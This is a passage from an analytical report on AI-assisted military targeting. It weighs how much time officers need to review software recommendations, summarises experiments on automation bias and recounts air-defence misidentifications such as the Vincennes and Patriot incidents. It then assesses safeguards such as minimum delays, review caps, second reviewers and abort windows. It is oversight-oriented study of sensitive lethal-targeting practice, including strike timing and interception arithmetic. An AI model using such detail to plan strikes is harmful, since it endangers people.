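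A rough test can separate the enemy's share of a shortage from one's own. Let T be the minutes a target will stay where it is, F the minutes the weapon needs to reach it, R the reviewers' total minutes in a day and N the number of targets that day. Then, on average, the time for judging one target is

the smaller of T − F and R / N

The enemy has imposed the limit if the time before the target leaves, minus the missile's flight time (T − F), is shorter than the reviewer time available per target (R / N); otherwise the attacker has. Suppose a launcher will leave in 10 minutes and a missile needs 4 to reach it, which gives an officer at most 6 minutes to decide. With 20 reviewers and 1,000 targets a day, R / N is 14.4 minutes, so the launcher's departure sets the limit. With 5,000 targets a day, R / N falls to 2.9 minutes, and her own army's pace leaves the officer less than half of the 6 minutes.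 A headquarters that will stand for years leaves ample time for review, so nearly all of the shortage comes from the attacker.

Reviewing fleeting targets quickly can even leave more time for the others. Suppose 310 of 1,000 targets in a day are fleeting, roughly the dynamic share in Iran, and each gets 6 minutes. Together they take 1,860 of the 14,400 minutes available. The remaining 690 can then have about 18 minutes each, more than the 14.4 minutes each target would get from an equal split. This works only if the fleeting targets don't all appear at once and reviewers can put the others aside. In that case, a real need to decide quickly about launchers doesn't justify rushing decisions about buildings.

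Surprise is a better reason for striking buildings quickly. CENTCOM's planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and Iran could have dispersed its people and weapons if the attack had come in stages. But surprise requires the missiles to land at nearly the same time, and staff can still choose the targets without rushing beforehand. They could have started earlier, asked for a later date, or removed sites that they hadn't checked against a recent image. If 20 of 1,000 sites had failed that check, 980 would have remained for the first day.

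On 1 March, an Iranian drone killed six US Army Reserve soldiers at a command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that an unpublished Army investigation called the Iranian bombardment of those first hours the most intense sustained air attack on American forces since the Second World War. A commander who expects such an attack has good reason to destroy launchers and drone stores as fast as he can, and may accept more risk of error in doing so.

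But the attack on Port Shuaiba is weak evidence for rushing strikes inside Iran. The defenders' immediate problem was that they didn't detect the drone. Witnesses said that nobody had fortified the site against such drones, and soldiers recalled prewar intelligence that placed the site on an Iranian target list. A surviving officer has complained to Congress that senior leaders ignored warnings, but the Army investigation concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent loss of life. If the officer is right, the soldiers had too little time to protect themselves that night because their leaders hadn't used the preceding weeks to prepare.

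## What a person can judge in seconds

An adult reads roughly four words a second, so an officer with ten seconds to decide can read about 40 words, or two or three sentences of a target file. An Israeli source said he spent 20 seconds on each target, which is enough time to read about 80 words. People take in pictures much faster than text, and experienced people make some good decisions almost instantly. How much the officer can judge therefore depends on what the decision requires and whether she has met such a case before.

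### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

Situational awareness is psychologists' term for a person's grasp of what is happening around her. In 1995 Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became the US Air Force's chief scientist, divided it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In the pickup truck case, the officer first has to notice the truck, the long object in the back and anyone standing nearby. She then has to work out whether the object is a rocket rail or an irrigation pipe. Finally, she has to estimate where the truck and the bystanders will be when a missile arrives.

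Each level takes time for a different reason. Perceiving takes time because the eyes pick up fine detail only near the point they focus on, and they move to a new point about three times a second. A crowded screen can take dozens of glances. Understanding is slow when the officer has to compare what she sees with another report or an old memory. Projecting is slow when she has to imagine what several people might do. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an article from an American advocacy group, adds that an operator who hasn't finished perceiving can't properly understand or project.

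ARI proposes a default wait of five seconds before many lethal strikes, based partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds couldn't build even a minimal picture of the road. Understanding kept improving up to about seven seconds, with little gain after that. An officer would probably need longer than a driver, because she has to establish who strangers are from processed data, while a driver sees an everyday scene through a windscreen and mainly has to avoid hitting anything.

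Many failures happen at the first level, perception. Debra Jones and Endsley sorted errors of awareness in aviation incident reports in 1996 and found that about three-quarters were failures to perceive something, while only a few percent were failures of projection. Software that marks a vehicle on the screen can help with perception failures, but the officer may then look less carefully at the unmarked parts of the screen, where the bystanders are.

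### How experts decide quickly

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 experienced fire commanders about difficult fires. The commanders had made most of their decisions in less than a minute. In more than 80% of 156 decisions, they had recognised the fire as a familiar type and thought of the usual response, without weighing it against alternatives. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. In his account, an expert with a moment to spare imagines carrying out the response and changes it if she foresees a problem. Boyd's arrow from orientation directly to action represents much the same process.

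Klein also studied a case from the 1991 Gulf War. Michael Riley, an officer on the British destroyer *Gloucester*, saw a radar contact heading from the Kuwaiti coast towards the fleet. On the screen it looked much like the American aircraft that had been returning along the same route. Riley felt almost at once that it was a missile. He waited about 40 seconds for a height reading, which showed that it was flying low, then shot it down. It was an Iraqi Silkworm anti-ship missile. Riley couldn't explain how he had known. Klein's team suggested that the radar had picked up the low-flying missile slightly farther from the coast than it usually picked up aircraft, and that Riley had noticed the difference without being aware of it.

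This is good evidence that a trained person can sometimes judge correctly in seconds, but poor evidence of how often that happens, because a case like Riley's becomes famous only when the hunch was right.

In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on the errors of intuition, tried to settle when people should trust an expert's quick judgment. They agreed on two conditions. The situation must contain regular signs of what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn those signs. Air-defence crews can meet the second condition partly in simulators, where they learn within minutes whether they were right. An officer who approves strikes on people because of their phone records may never find out which of them were fighters, so after 1,000 approvals she will be faster and more confident but not necessarily more accurate.

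In an unfamiliar case, an expert sometimes notices that something is wrong without knowing what. One of Klein's fire lieutenants ordered his crew out of a burning house because the room was too hot and the fire too quiet. The floor collapsed soon afterwards, and he learned only then that the fire was in the basement. Leaving was safe even though he didn't understand the situation. But a ship's officer who may be facing an approaching missile has no response that is safe whether or not the missile is real.

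At other times an unfamiliar case looks like a familiar one. The expert then matches it to the wrong pattern and feels as sure as usual. Extra seconds won't help her much unless something prompts her to look again.

### Military officers with four seconds

Few experiments have put serving personnel under this kind of pressure. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to act as drone operators. In each trial they read a scenario and decided whether to attack a group of enemies. In some trials, the attack was either clearly justified or clearly unjustified. In the "moral" trials, an attack would endanger civilians or infrastructure, but holding back could put allied troops at risk. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, and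 did the task both with and without recommendations from an AI.

They attacked in 96% of the clearly justified cases, 2% of the clearly unjustified ones and 60% of the moral ones. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of the deadline or the AI on these rates, but participants felt less responsible with the AI and with the shorter deadline. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at an average of 75.2 when they decided alone and 69.1 with the AI, and at 73.3 with 15 seconds and 70.8 with 4. In the moral trials, the shorter deadline lowered the average from 73.8 to 70.3.

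These are small drops on a 200-point scale, and the officers still felt largely responsible. Attack rates also held steady, but an average of 60% can stay the same while people choose different targets, for instance if haste leads them to attack some they would have spared and spare others. The moral trials had no agreed right answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether the decisions got worse. Salatino and colleagues think their result supports the idea that time pressure makes people rely too much on automation, but they give no figures for how often participants followed the AI, so they didn't test that idea directly.

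In an earlier experiment by the same team, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets again played drone operators. The AI's behavior in morally difficult cases did influence their decisions in this experiment, and they again felt less responsible when working with an AI.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports more mixed results from an experiment on a military task, detecting undersea threats. Participants used automatic cues about possible targets sensibly, and tiredness didn't change how they used them. But the cues didn't help them detect threats at times of day when they were alert. Tired participants became more confident in their false alarms, which is worrying because a confident officer has less reason to ask for a second opinion.

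### Deadlines and reliance on advice

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured how a deadline affects reliance on AI advice. Online volunteers solved logic puzzles in which they had to choose the best medicine for a sick alien, given its symptoms and its own set of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some volunteers saw the recommendation with the puzzle. Others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing it.

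The researchers created time pressure with a 60-second on-screen countdown for each puzzle. The countdown turned red at zero, but people could still take longer. Over-reliance meant giving the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best.

In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between periods with and without a timer. Among those who saw the AI's recommendation straight away, over-reliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked against the clock kept working faster after it was gone, so in the second experiment they gave 316 new volunteers either a timer throughout or none at all. This time the increase in over-reliance was statistically significant. Army officers who learn to review targets during a rushed week might likewise keep the same habits in a quiet one.

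The deadline barely lowered overall scores. In the first experiment, volunteers who saw the AI's recommendation immediately scored 74% without the timer and 72% with it, and the timer cut their average time per puzzle from 48 seconds to 39. The AI alone would have scored 70%. People without any AI scored just under 60% either way, so hurried volunteers with the AI did better than unhurried ones without it. The deadline did harm only when the AI was wrong, which is when an army most needs a human reviewer.

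Salatino and colleagues summarise two other experiments with stricter deadlines. In a luggage-screening task by Rieger and Manzey, people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image. The shorter deadline made them less accurate whether or not software helped them, and they agreed with many of its wrong recommendations. Tatasciore and Loft gave people 12 or 25 seconds for each decision in a task assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions, and the people with 12 seconds caught fewer of the software's errors.

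But Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people were more likely to follow an AI's suggestion when they had longer for the final decision. Participants formed their own view before they saw the suggestion. People who have already reached an answer may need that extra time to consider the suggestion and change their minds, and may keep their first answer if they are hurried.

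The order therefore matters as much as the deadline. An officer reviewing a list of targets usually sees the software's conclusion first, so she is more like the volunteers who saw the recommendation with the puzzle. Psychologists call such a starting point an anchor, and Swaroop and colleagues note that people may stop adjusting away from it too early when time is short. Amoroso and colleagues add that people tend to treat the information in front of them as all there is, a habit Kahneman described. The officer can see the name on the list, but to find a reason for removing it, she has to look for information that isn't on the screen.

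### Wrong advice without a deadline

People also follow bad advice when nobody is hurrying them. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. They then showed one of the photographs again without its symbol. Participants said whether it had been marked enemy or civilian, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. Before the task, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take it seriously.

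The robot disagreed with participants in a random half of the trials, whether or not they were right. In the first experiment, 135 students changed their identification in 58% of those trials. In the second, 423 adults online did so in 67%. The students' accuracy fell from 72% at first to 54% after the robot contradicted them, and the online group's fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than chance. Since the robot agreed in the other half of the trials, the students' accuracy over the whole task fell by roughly 9 percentage points.

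Participants may have deferred to the robot because they were unsure of their own judgment. They had only glimpsed the photographs, and those who gave way had been less confident to begin with. A deadline doesn't explain their deference, since they could take as long as they liked over the final choice. The online group rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, and a person who believes that has a sensible reason to follow the robot. The belief was mistaken, but nobody told them during the task whether they or the robot had been right, so they had no way to correct it. An officer whose army doesn't tell her which strikes were mistaken is in a similar position.

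It is mildly reassuring that people were more reluctant to change their minds when they had first identified the target as civilian. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that bad advice to kill might be less persuasive than bad advice to hold fire.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a much larger test with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly or completely obscured aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. They changed it in 23% of rounds. This rate is far lower than in Holbrook's experiments at least partly because it includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer. If right and wrong advice were equally common, the advice contradicted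 the first answer about half the time, and people switched in somewhat less than half of those cases.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how people's knowledge of AI affected their response to its advice. They estimated that people who knew least changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, those with a moderate background 25%, and those who knew most 16%. A short introductory course might therefore make officers trust AI more than no course would. People changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both a shorter deadline and a more obscured aircraft, so we can't isolate the effect of having three seconds less.

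Attitudes to AI may matter as well as knowledge. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) showed participants pictures of real and computer-generated faces, along with guidance attributed to either an AI or people. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* reports their finding that people with a positive view of AI may be more easily misled by it.

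Experience helps professionals resist wrong AI suggestions, but even experts can be misled. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% for inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% for very experienced ones. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports a similar pattern among doctors using a made-up AI aid to diagnose ear infections. On its measure of automation bias, where values above 1 mean that the AI misled people, medical students scored 1.4 and doctors with at least 11 years' experience scored 0.9.

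### People who ignore good advice

Some people instead trust software too little. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave the AI's predictions less weight than they deserved, mainly because they overestimated their own judgment. But they also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in that experiment let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction.

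Supporters of speed propose something close to this, and it seems sensible for fact-checking. It works less well for targeting if the software is confident about the wrong things. The software would be confident about a convincing decoy, for example, so it wouldn't refer the decoy to the officer as it would an uncertain case.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people's distrust of an adviser depends on how the adviser is described. Participants followed a human analyst more readily than an AI when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, but they preferred the AI when told that the adviser was still in training.

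### How many errors get through

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors leaves 40 wrong targets, while one who catches 10% leaves 90. The table also shows what would happen if reviewers caught wrong nominations as often as Dratsch's radiologists overcame wrong suggestions. Nobody knows whether targeting officers would do as well.

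| Reviewer | Wrong nominations | Share caught | Wrong nominations approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| As very experienced radiologists | 100 | 46% | About 54 |
| As inexperienced radiologists | 100 | 20% | About 80 |
| Hurried | 100 | 10% | 90 |
| Hurried, with better software | 50 | 10% | 45 |

The last row describes a problem that good engineering can create. Salatino and colleagues note that people seem to over-rely on automation more often when it is very reliable. Suppose developers reduce the software's errors from 100 to 50, but the reviewer comes to trust it so much that she catches only 10% of them instead of 60%. She now mistakenly approves 45 errors instead of 40. The software and reviewer together perform slightly worse than before, although the software's own test results would look excellent.

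The share of errors she catches also does not fully measure her skill. A reviewer who rejected 60% of nominations at random would catch about 60 of the 100 errors but also reject about 540 of the 900 correct nominations. A useful reviewer has to tell wrong nominations from correct ones, which again requires evidence beyond the software's output.

The 100 errors are not equally easy to catch. She may need only two seconds to reject a tractor labelled as a tank. A shopkeeper flagged for having a fighter's old phone number could take her an hour to rule out, because everything on the screen is true and only the conclusion is wrong. If her time shrinks from ten minutes to ten seconds, the errors that remain will mostly be of the second kind, which are also the hardest for anyone else to notice later.

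### From the laboratory to combat

None of these percentages applies directly to a command post. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task doesn't resemble real military identification procedures and wasn't especially stressful. Their participants were students and online volunteers, and Swaroop's were also online volunteers. Horowitz and Kahn defend using the general public by arguing that identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior staff. But in practice rounds without a time limit, their participants correctly identified only 2.65 of 5 aircraft on average, little better than guessing. A trained crew would have better reasons to trust its own judgment.

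Officers also have choices that most experiments exclude. *Robots in the moral loop* objects that earlier research on moral advice from machines mostly used short encounters and dilemmas with only two answers. A real officer may be able to ask for another drone pass, a smaller bomb or a delay until morning, and she often works with colleagues who see different information.

Other differences make combat harder. In the experiments by Holbrook and by Swaroop, the machine's advice was unsound at least 40% of the time, which gave people many chances to become suspicious. If a targeting system is wrong once in 50 cases, an officer may work a whole shift without seeing an error, and then has to notice one when she is tired. Participants also risked nothing by contradicting the machine, whereas an officer may have a superior who wants the strike approved. Amoroso and colleagues point out that subordinates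 tend to copy a superior's trust in the software.

Studies of students, radiologists and the general public have found that people often accept wrong advice from machines, and soldiers probably do too. The evidence that deadlines make this worse is less consistent. Results depend on the task, whether people see the advice before forming their own view, and how the researchers create the time pressure. An army could measure how many errors its reviewers catch in ten seconds by inserting known errors into exercises.

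### Misidentified aircraft

In air defence, trained crews have had only minutes or seconds to decide. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use US Army and Navy incidents as one of three case studies and warn that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. In the most famous case, however, the computer had the right information and the crew misread it.

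On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. According to the official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the captain had less than four minutes between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, while he was directing a gun battle.

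The ship's Aegis system recorded an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but some of the crew reported a fighter descending and speeding up as it approached. One operator had picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and attributed it to the airliner. The displays showed altitude as a number, so the crew had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. The investigators thought that stress and expectation had led crew members to unknowingly distort the data. The crew had reason to expect an attack because an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American warship, the *Stark*, in the Gulf the year before, killing 37 sailors.

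Software that announced "climbing" might have saved the airliner, so supporters of speed can fairly cite this case. Supporters of human judgment can cite it too, because the captain of the frigate *Sides* followed the same aircraft from nearby and concluded that it was no threat. He had about as much time as the other captain, but he wasn't in a gun battle and could give the aircraft far more attention.

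In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had wrongly classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The Patriot crew checked for an identification signal and got no reply, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed, and they believed they were about to be hit.

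Accounts differ widely on how much time the crew had. ARI writes that the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, whereas the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry also concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. Waiting a few more seconds might therefore have saved two lives, but if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same wait could have killed the crew.

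The Patriot crew had other disadvantages that a longer deadline wouldn't have removed. Their training had focused on recognising threats and did little to prepare them for false alarms. Much of their communications equipment hadn't arrived, so they had limited information about the friendly aircraft around them. Horowitz and Kahn describe the fatal Patriot accidents of 2003 as a cascade of human and machine failures, made easier by the organisation's habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

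On 22 December 2024, the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18 fighters over the Red Sea. Its captain believed they were cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships there. One of the cruiser's missiles destroyed a fighter, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the other narrowly missed. In an investigation published a year later, the Navy concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to the captain. It criticised the ship's lack of training with the rest of its carrier group, and found that the crew hadn't challenged the captain's mistaken view of the situation forcefully enough. More time would have helped him only if someone with doubts had used it to speak up.

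## Which safeguards keep human authority when the loop runs faster than thought

A safeguard has to fit the way a decision goes wrong. Some give an officer more time, some give her better evidence, and others determine what the weapon does if she never decides. Most of the public evidence for these safeguards comes from other jobs in which people check a machine's work or look through long series of images.

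### A five-second minimum

The simplest safeguard is a minimum delay before a weapon can fire. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack.

In a hypothetical case, an officer is aboard a destroyer in the South China Sea when her software recommends attacking a fast boat, with a confidence score of 94%. She has time to read the score, but not to ask whether the radio emitter the software linked to the boat is really aboard. She approves the strike, and the system logs her approval.

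The choice of five seconds is based partly on the driving studies described earlier, in which less than about three seconds was too little. For an upper limit, ARI cites research on combat identification, in which delays of roughly ten seconds in updating positions made identification much less effective. It concludes that waiting has real disadvantages by that point.

That upper limit is doubtful. Outdated positions make identification harder, but an officer who watches live video for ten seconds has newer information at the end than at the start. She may lose a moving target in that time, but that is a different problem. Nothing in the identification research supports keeping the minimum below ten seconds for a parked truck.

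ARI's proposed wait is a minimum, and commanders could require longer ones where many civilians are nearby, the target is ambiguous or the harm is hard to reverse. It would apply by default to lethal decisions about people and "platforms", such as ships and vehicles, unless the decision was time-critical. Operational commanders could waive it, so the commander who most wants to strike quickly could decide whether the rule applies to him. Waivers would be harder to abuse if each one expired within hours and commanders had to give a reason for it, because investigators could then count and compare them.

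ARI concedes that a long wait could also give China or Russia an advantage if their systems fired without one. But in the worked example, a five-second wait would lengthen the 12-minute cycle without human approval by only 0.7%.

The proposed five-second minimum would also have changed little in the best-known cases. The Israeli source who described spending about 20 seconds on each Lavender target took four times that long. At five seconds each, one officer could approve 720 targets an hour, having read about 20 words on each. If the minimum applied to every target separately, it would usefully prevent officers from approving targets instantly or approving a whole list with one click. But an army could obey the rule and still have officers approving strikes they hadn't examined.

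### The exemption for incoming missiles

ARI exempts systems that shoot at munitions already in flight. Trophy and Iron Fist, for example, protect vehicles by destroying rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles within milliseconds. These munitions arrive too quickly for a person to respond in time.

For a ship, the cost of waiting depends on how fast the missile flies. Over 20 kilometres:

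20,000 m ÷ 300 m/s ≈ 67 seconds, so five seconds is about 7% of the time

20,000 m ÷ 1,700 m/s ≈ 12 seconds, so five seconds is over 40% of the time

An interceptor flying at 1,000 metres a second meets the faster missile 7.4 kilometres from the ship if it launches at once. If it launches five seconds later, it meets the missile 4.3 kilometres away, and a miss leaves the ship about 2.5 seconds instead of 4.4. Against the slower missile, the same wait moves the meeting point only from 15.4 kilometres to 14.2.

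A rule could therefore base the exemption on the time left before impact. If it exempted only threats less than 50 seconds from impact, the five-second wait would never use more than a tenth of the time available. The officer would get that wait for the slower missile and for a drone flying at 50 metres a second, which needs almost seven minutes to cover the distance.

An exemption for incoming missiles also has a weakness, because if the exemption depends on how a target is labelled, a wrong label removes the time that someone needs to correct it. ARI's own example is the loss of the British Tornado in 2003, though ARI accepts that a five-second wait might not have prevented it. The Patriot battery's software had labelled the Tornado a missile, so the exemption would have applied and the crew would have had no guaranteed wait. The *Gettysburg*'s captain also believed that he was firing at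 missiles.

### Limits on targets per reviewer

If the army capped how many strikes an officer could review in a day, it would have to add staff or drop targets once reviewers reached the cap. A minimum wait for each strike doesn't set that limit.

Medicine has a precedent for limiting how quickly people make judgments. In the 1980s, American newspapers reported that overworked laboratory technicians were missing cancers in cervical smears. Congress tightened the law in 1988, and federal rules now let a technician examine at most 100 slides a day, spread over at least eight hours. A technician who examines 100 slides in eight hours has an average of 4.8 minutes for each.

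Software later created pressure to raise the cap. Some programs pick out the most suspicious-looking parts of a slide, and regulators count a slide as half if the technician examines only those parts. She can then handle up to 200 a day, as long as the software has picked the right places to look. An army would face the same temptation to raise its cap whenever its targeting software improved.

Suppose an army required reviewers to spend an average of ten minutes on each target. The 20 reviewers assumed earlier for the Iran campaign would have 14,400 minutes a day between them, enough to review 1,440 targets. That limit would have allowed the 1,000 targets of the first day but not the 5,000 a day that Maven could reportedly process. An average is better than a fixed time for each target because it lets an officer spend two minutes on a launcher that is about to move and half an hour on an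 occupied block of flats.

The laboratory rules show that a government can enforce such a limit, but not how many targeting mistakes it would prevent. The limit will also let some real targets escape when there are more than reviewers can handle, and the army will need to decide which ones to review first.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Extra time helps more if the officer uses it to form her own view. An interface can show her the video and reports first, prompt her to record what she thinks they show, and only then reveal the software's recommendation.

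The computer scientists Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this idea in 2021 with 199 people, who chose ingredients to lower the carbohydrates in a meal. Some saw an AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, request the suggestion or wait for it. These requirements reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so an army that chooses software by user ratings may reject the most effective designs.

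Holbrook's participants also answered first, yet most deferred to a robot that contradicted them, so making people answer first isn't enough. A disagreement between officer and software should therefore lead to new evidence, such as another drone pass or a call to an observer on the ground. If the interface only prompts her to reconsider, she may drop a correct judgment because the software's answer sounds more certain.

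This design works only if a person can interpret the evidence. An officer can judge a truck in a video before she sees its label, but she can't form a view of a whole district's phone records before a program picks someone out. In such cases, the interface could at least list the facts the recommendation depends on and show which of them someone has checked. ARI's imagined officer would then see that the link between the emitter and the boat was only the software's inference.

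### What the weapon does if nobody decides

In the worked example, the software delivers 60 cases an hour and the officer can decide only 6. If the weapon fires only with her approval, the other 54 cases lapse, but if it fires unless she objects, all 54 strikes go ahead without review. Her workload is the same either way, so the outcome of those 54 cases depends entirely on a setting that someone chose beforehand.

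*Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, Marcel Scherrenburg's paper for NATO's command-and-control centre, describes automation that acts once every part of a system shows a green signal. A missile-defence system can fire this way within set limits, but Scherrenburg warns that circumstances those limits don't cover may cause trouble. In the earlier case of the passenger plane without power, the radar, the launcher and the confidence score could all have shown green.

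The Patriot accident that killed an American F-18 pilot in 2003 shows how a default setting can cause a launch the crew didn't intend. The battery's software had reported a missile that didn't exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the crew moved the launchers from standby to ready to prepare to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so the battery fired by itself. If the system had required a separate human command to launch, the same step would only have readied the missiles.

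A default of not firing carries little risk when the target is a building that will still be there tomorrow, but it can be fatal for a ship under attack, where an officer busy with one missile may never get to the next. Commanders could set the default by asking who is likely to die if nobody responds in time.

### A second reviewer

Two reviewers should catch more mistakes than one. If each catches 60 of 100 wrong recommendations and they miss errors independently, about 16 errors get past both, compared with 40 for a single reviewer.

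But two officers who look at the same screen tend to miss the same things. Suppose 30 of the 100 errors can't be seen on the screen, as when a shopkeeper has a fighter's old phone number. Each officer still catches 60 errors, all of them among the other 70. Together they miss about 31, so the second officer prevents about 9 mistakes, instead of the 24 expected if the two missed errors independently.

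The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues found even less benefit from a second person in a simulated flight experiment published in 2000. Two-person crews followed wrong automated instructions as often as people working alone, and were just as likely to miss events that the automation hadn't announced. Each member may have assumed that the other was checking.

A better second reviewer would have different evidence and wouldn't know the first officer's answer. A civilian-harm specialist with a recent map of schools and clinics could fill this role, but CENTCOM's civilian-harm team had reportedly shrunk from ten people to one before the Minab strike. Requiring two full reviews per target would also halve the number of targets the same workforce could handle.

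An army short of reviewers could check a sample of its planned or completed strikes, much as American laboratories must re-examine at least 10% of the cervical smears that a technician has called normal. Checking a strike could protect people only if it happened before the attack, but a later check would still show commanders how many mistakes their reviewers were missing.

### Abort windows

Some weapons let a person change her mind after launch. A laser-guided missile follows a spot of light that the crew keeps on the target. If a child appears, the crew can move the spot to an empty place chosen beforehand. American crews call this "shifting cold".

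The crew can redirect the missile for only part of its flight. Suppose the missile flies for 30 seconds, the crew needs 3 seconds to notice a child and react, and the missile can't turn far enough during the last 7 seconds. The crew can then save the child only if the child appears in the first 20 seconds.

To keep this option, the aircraft must stay within range and someone must watch each missile, which limits how many the crew can launch. Weapons that take new orders by radio avoid part of this problem but depend on a link that an enemy can jam. An abort window helps only if new information arrives during the flight. Recent Tomahawks can receive new instructions in flight, but at Minab this would have made no difference unless someone had been looking for fresh evidence about a site that the database listed as military.

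### Training and records

Officers learn to check software more carefully by experiencing its mistakes than by being told about them. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated plant. Those who had met failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although some still checked too little. Skitka and colleagues found that training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but no better at noticing what the automation had missed. After such training, a targeting officer might still overlook a family that the software hasn't marked.

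Airport X-ray machines occasionally insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag, then show the screener whether she caught it. This gives her regular practice and lets managers measure how many threats she finds. An army could insert known errors into live work as well as into exercises, but it would need a reliable way to keep the test cases from triggering weapons.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gives agencies 120 days to develop an AI curriculum that covers the limitations of current systems as well as their capabilities. A short course may not be enough, since Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a little knowledge can increase people's trust in AI.

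Records can change what officers do before a strike if the officers know that someone will read them. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that participants made fewer automation errors when told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An army that questions its officers only about delays can't expect the same effect.

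A useful record would include what the software recommended, what evidence the officer opened, how long she looked at it, whether she disagreed and what the strike actually hit. If a log holds only her name and the time of approval, investigators can blame her but can't tell whether she had any chance to notice the mistake. Such records cost little compared with a missile, but some will have to stay secret because a hostile army that captured them would learn a great deal.

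### When software checks the person

In *Who is controlling whom?* (2023), Markus Christen, Thomas Burri and colleagues discuss security decisions that people make under stress with little information. They consider having AI control the people making these decisions, as an alternative to the usual arrangement in which people control AI. In a strike, an officer would make the decision, and software could warn, delay or stop her.

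F-16 pilots already accept a system that automatically takes control if the aircraft is about to fly into the ground and they don't react. It has saved more than ten pilots since the US Air Force introduced it in 2014. The task is unusually easy to automate, because maps reliably show where the ground is and no pilot wants to hit it.

Software could similarly block an attack when a recent image shows signs of a protected site or object, such as a playground. Such a check might have helped at Minab if it had used newer images than the planners did. If the software can only block strikes, its mistakes won't add anyone to a target list.

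They can still have victims. Suppose officers approve 1,000 strikes, of which 50 are wrong, and the software objects to 90% of the wrong ones and 5% of the others:

0.90 × 50 = 45 correct objections

0.05 × 950 ≈ 48 mistaken objections

More than half of the objections are mistaken. If officers can't override them, about 48 sound strikes are stopped, and a launcher that survives may kill someone. If officers can override them, they may do so out of habit. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug-safety alerts on their computers.

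A delay seems a better compromise for targets that aren't about to move. The software would display the reason for the delay, and a different officer would have to review the evidence before the strike could go ahead. The decision would remain a human one, and a mistaken objection would delay the strike by minutes. A firm veto might protect more civilians, but it would reduce the human authority over the use of force that the safeguard is meant to preserve.

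### Directive 3000.09

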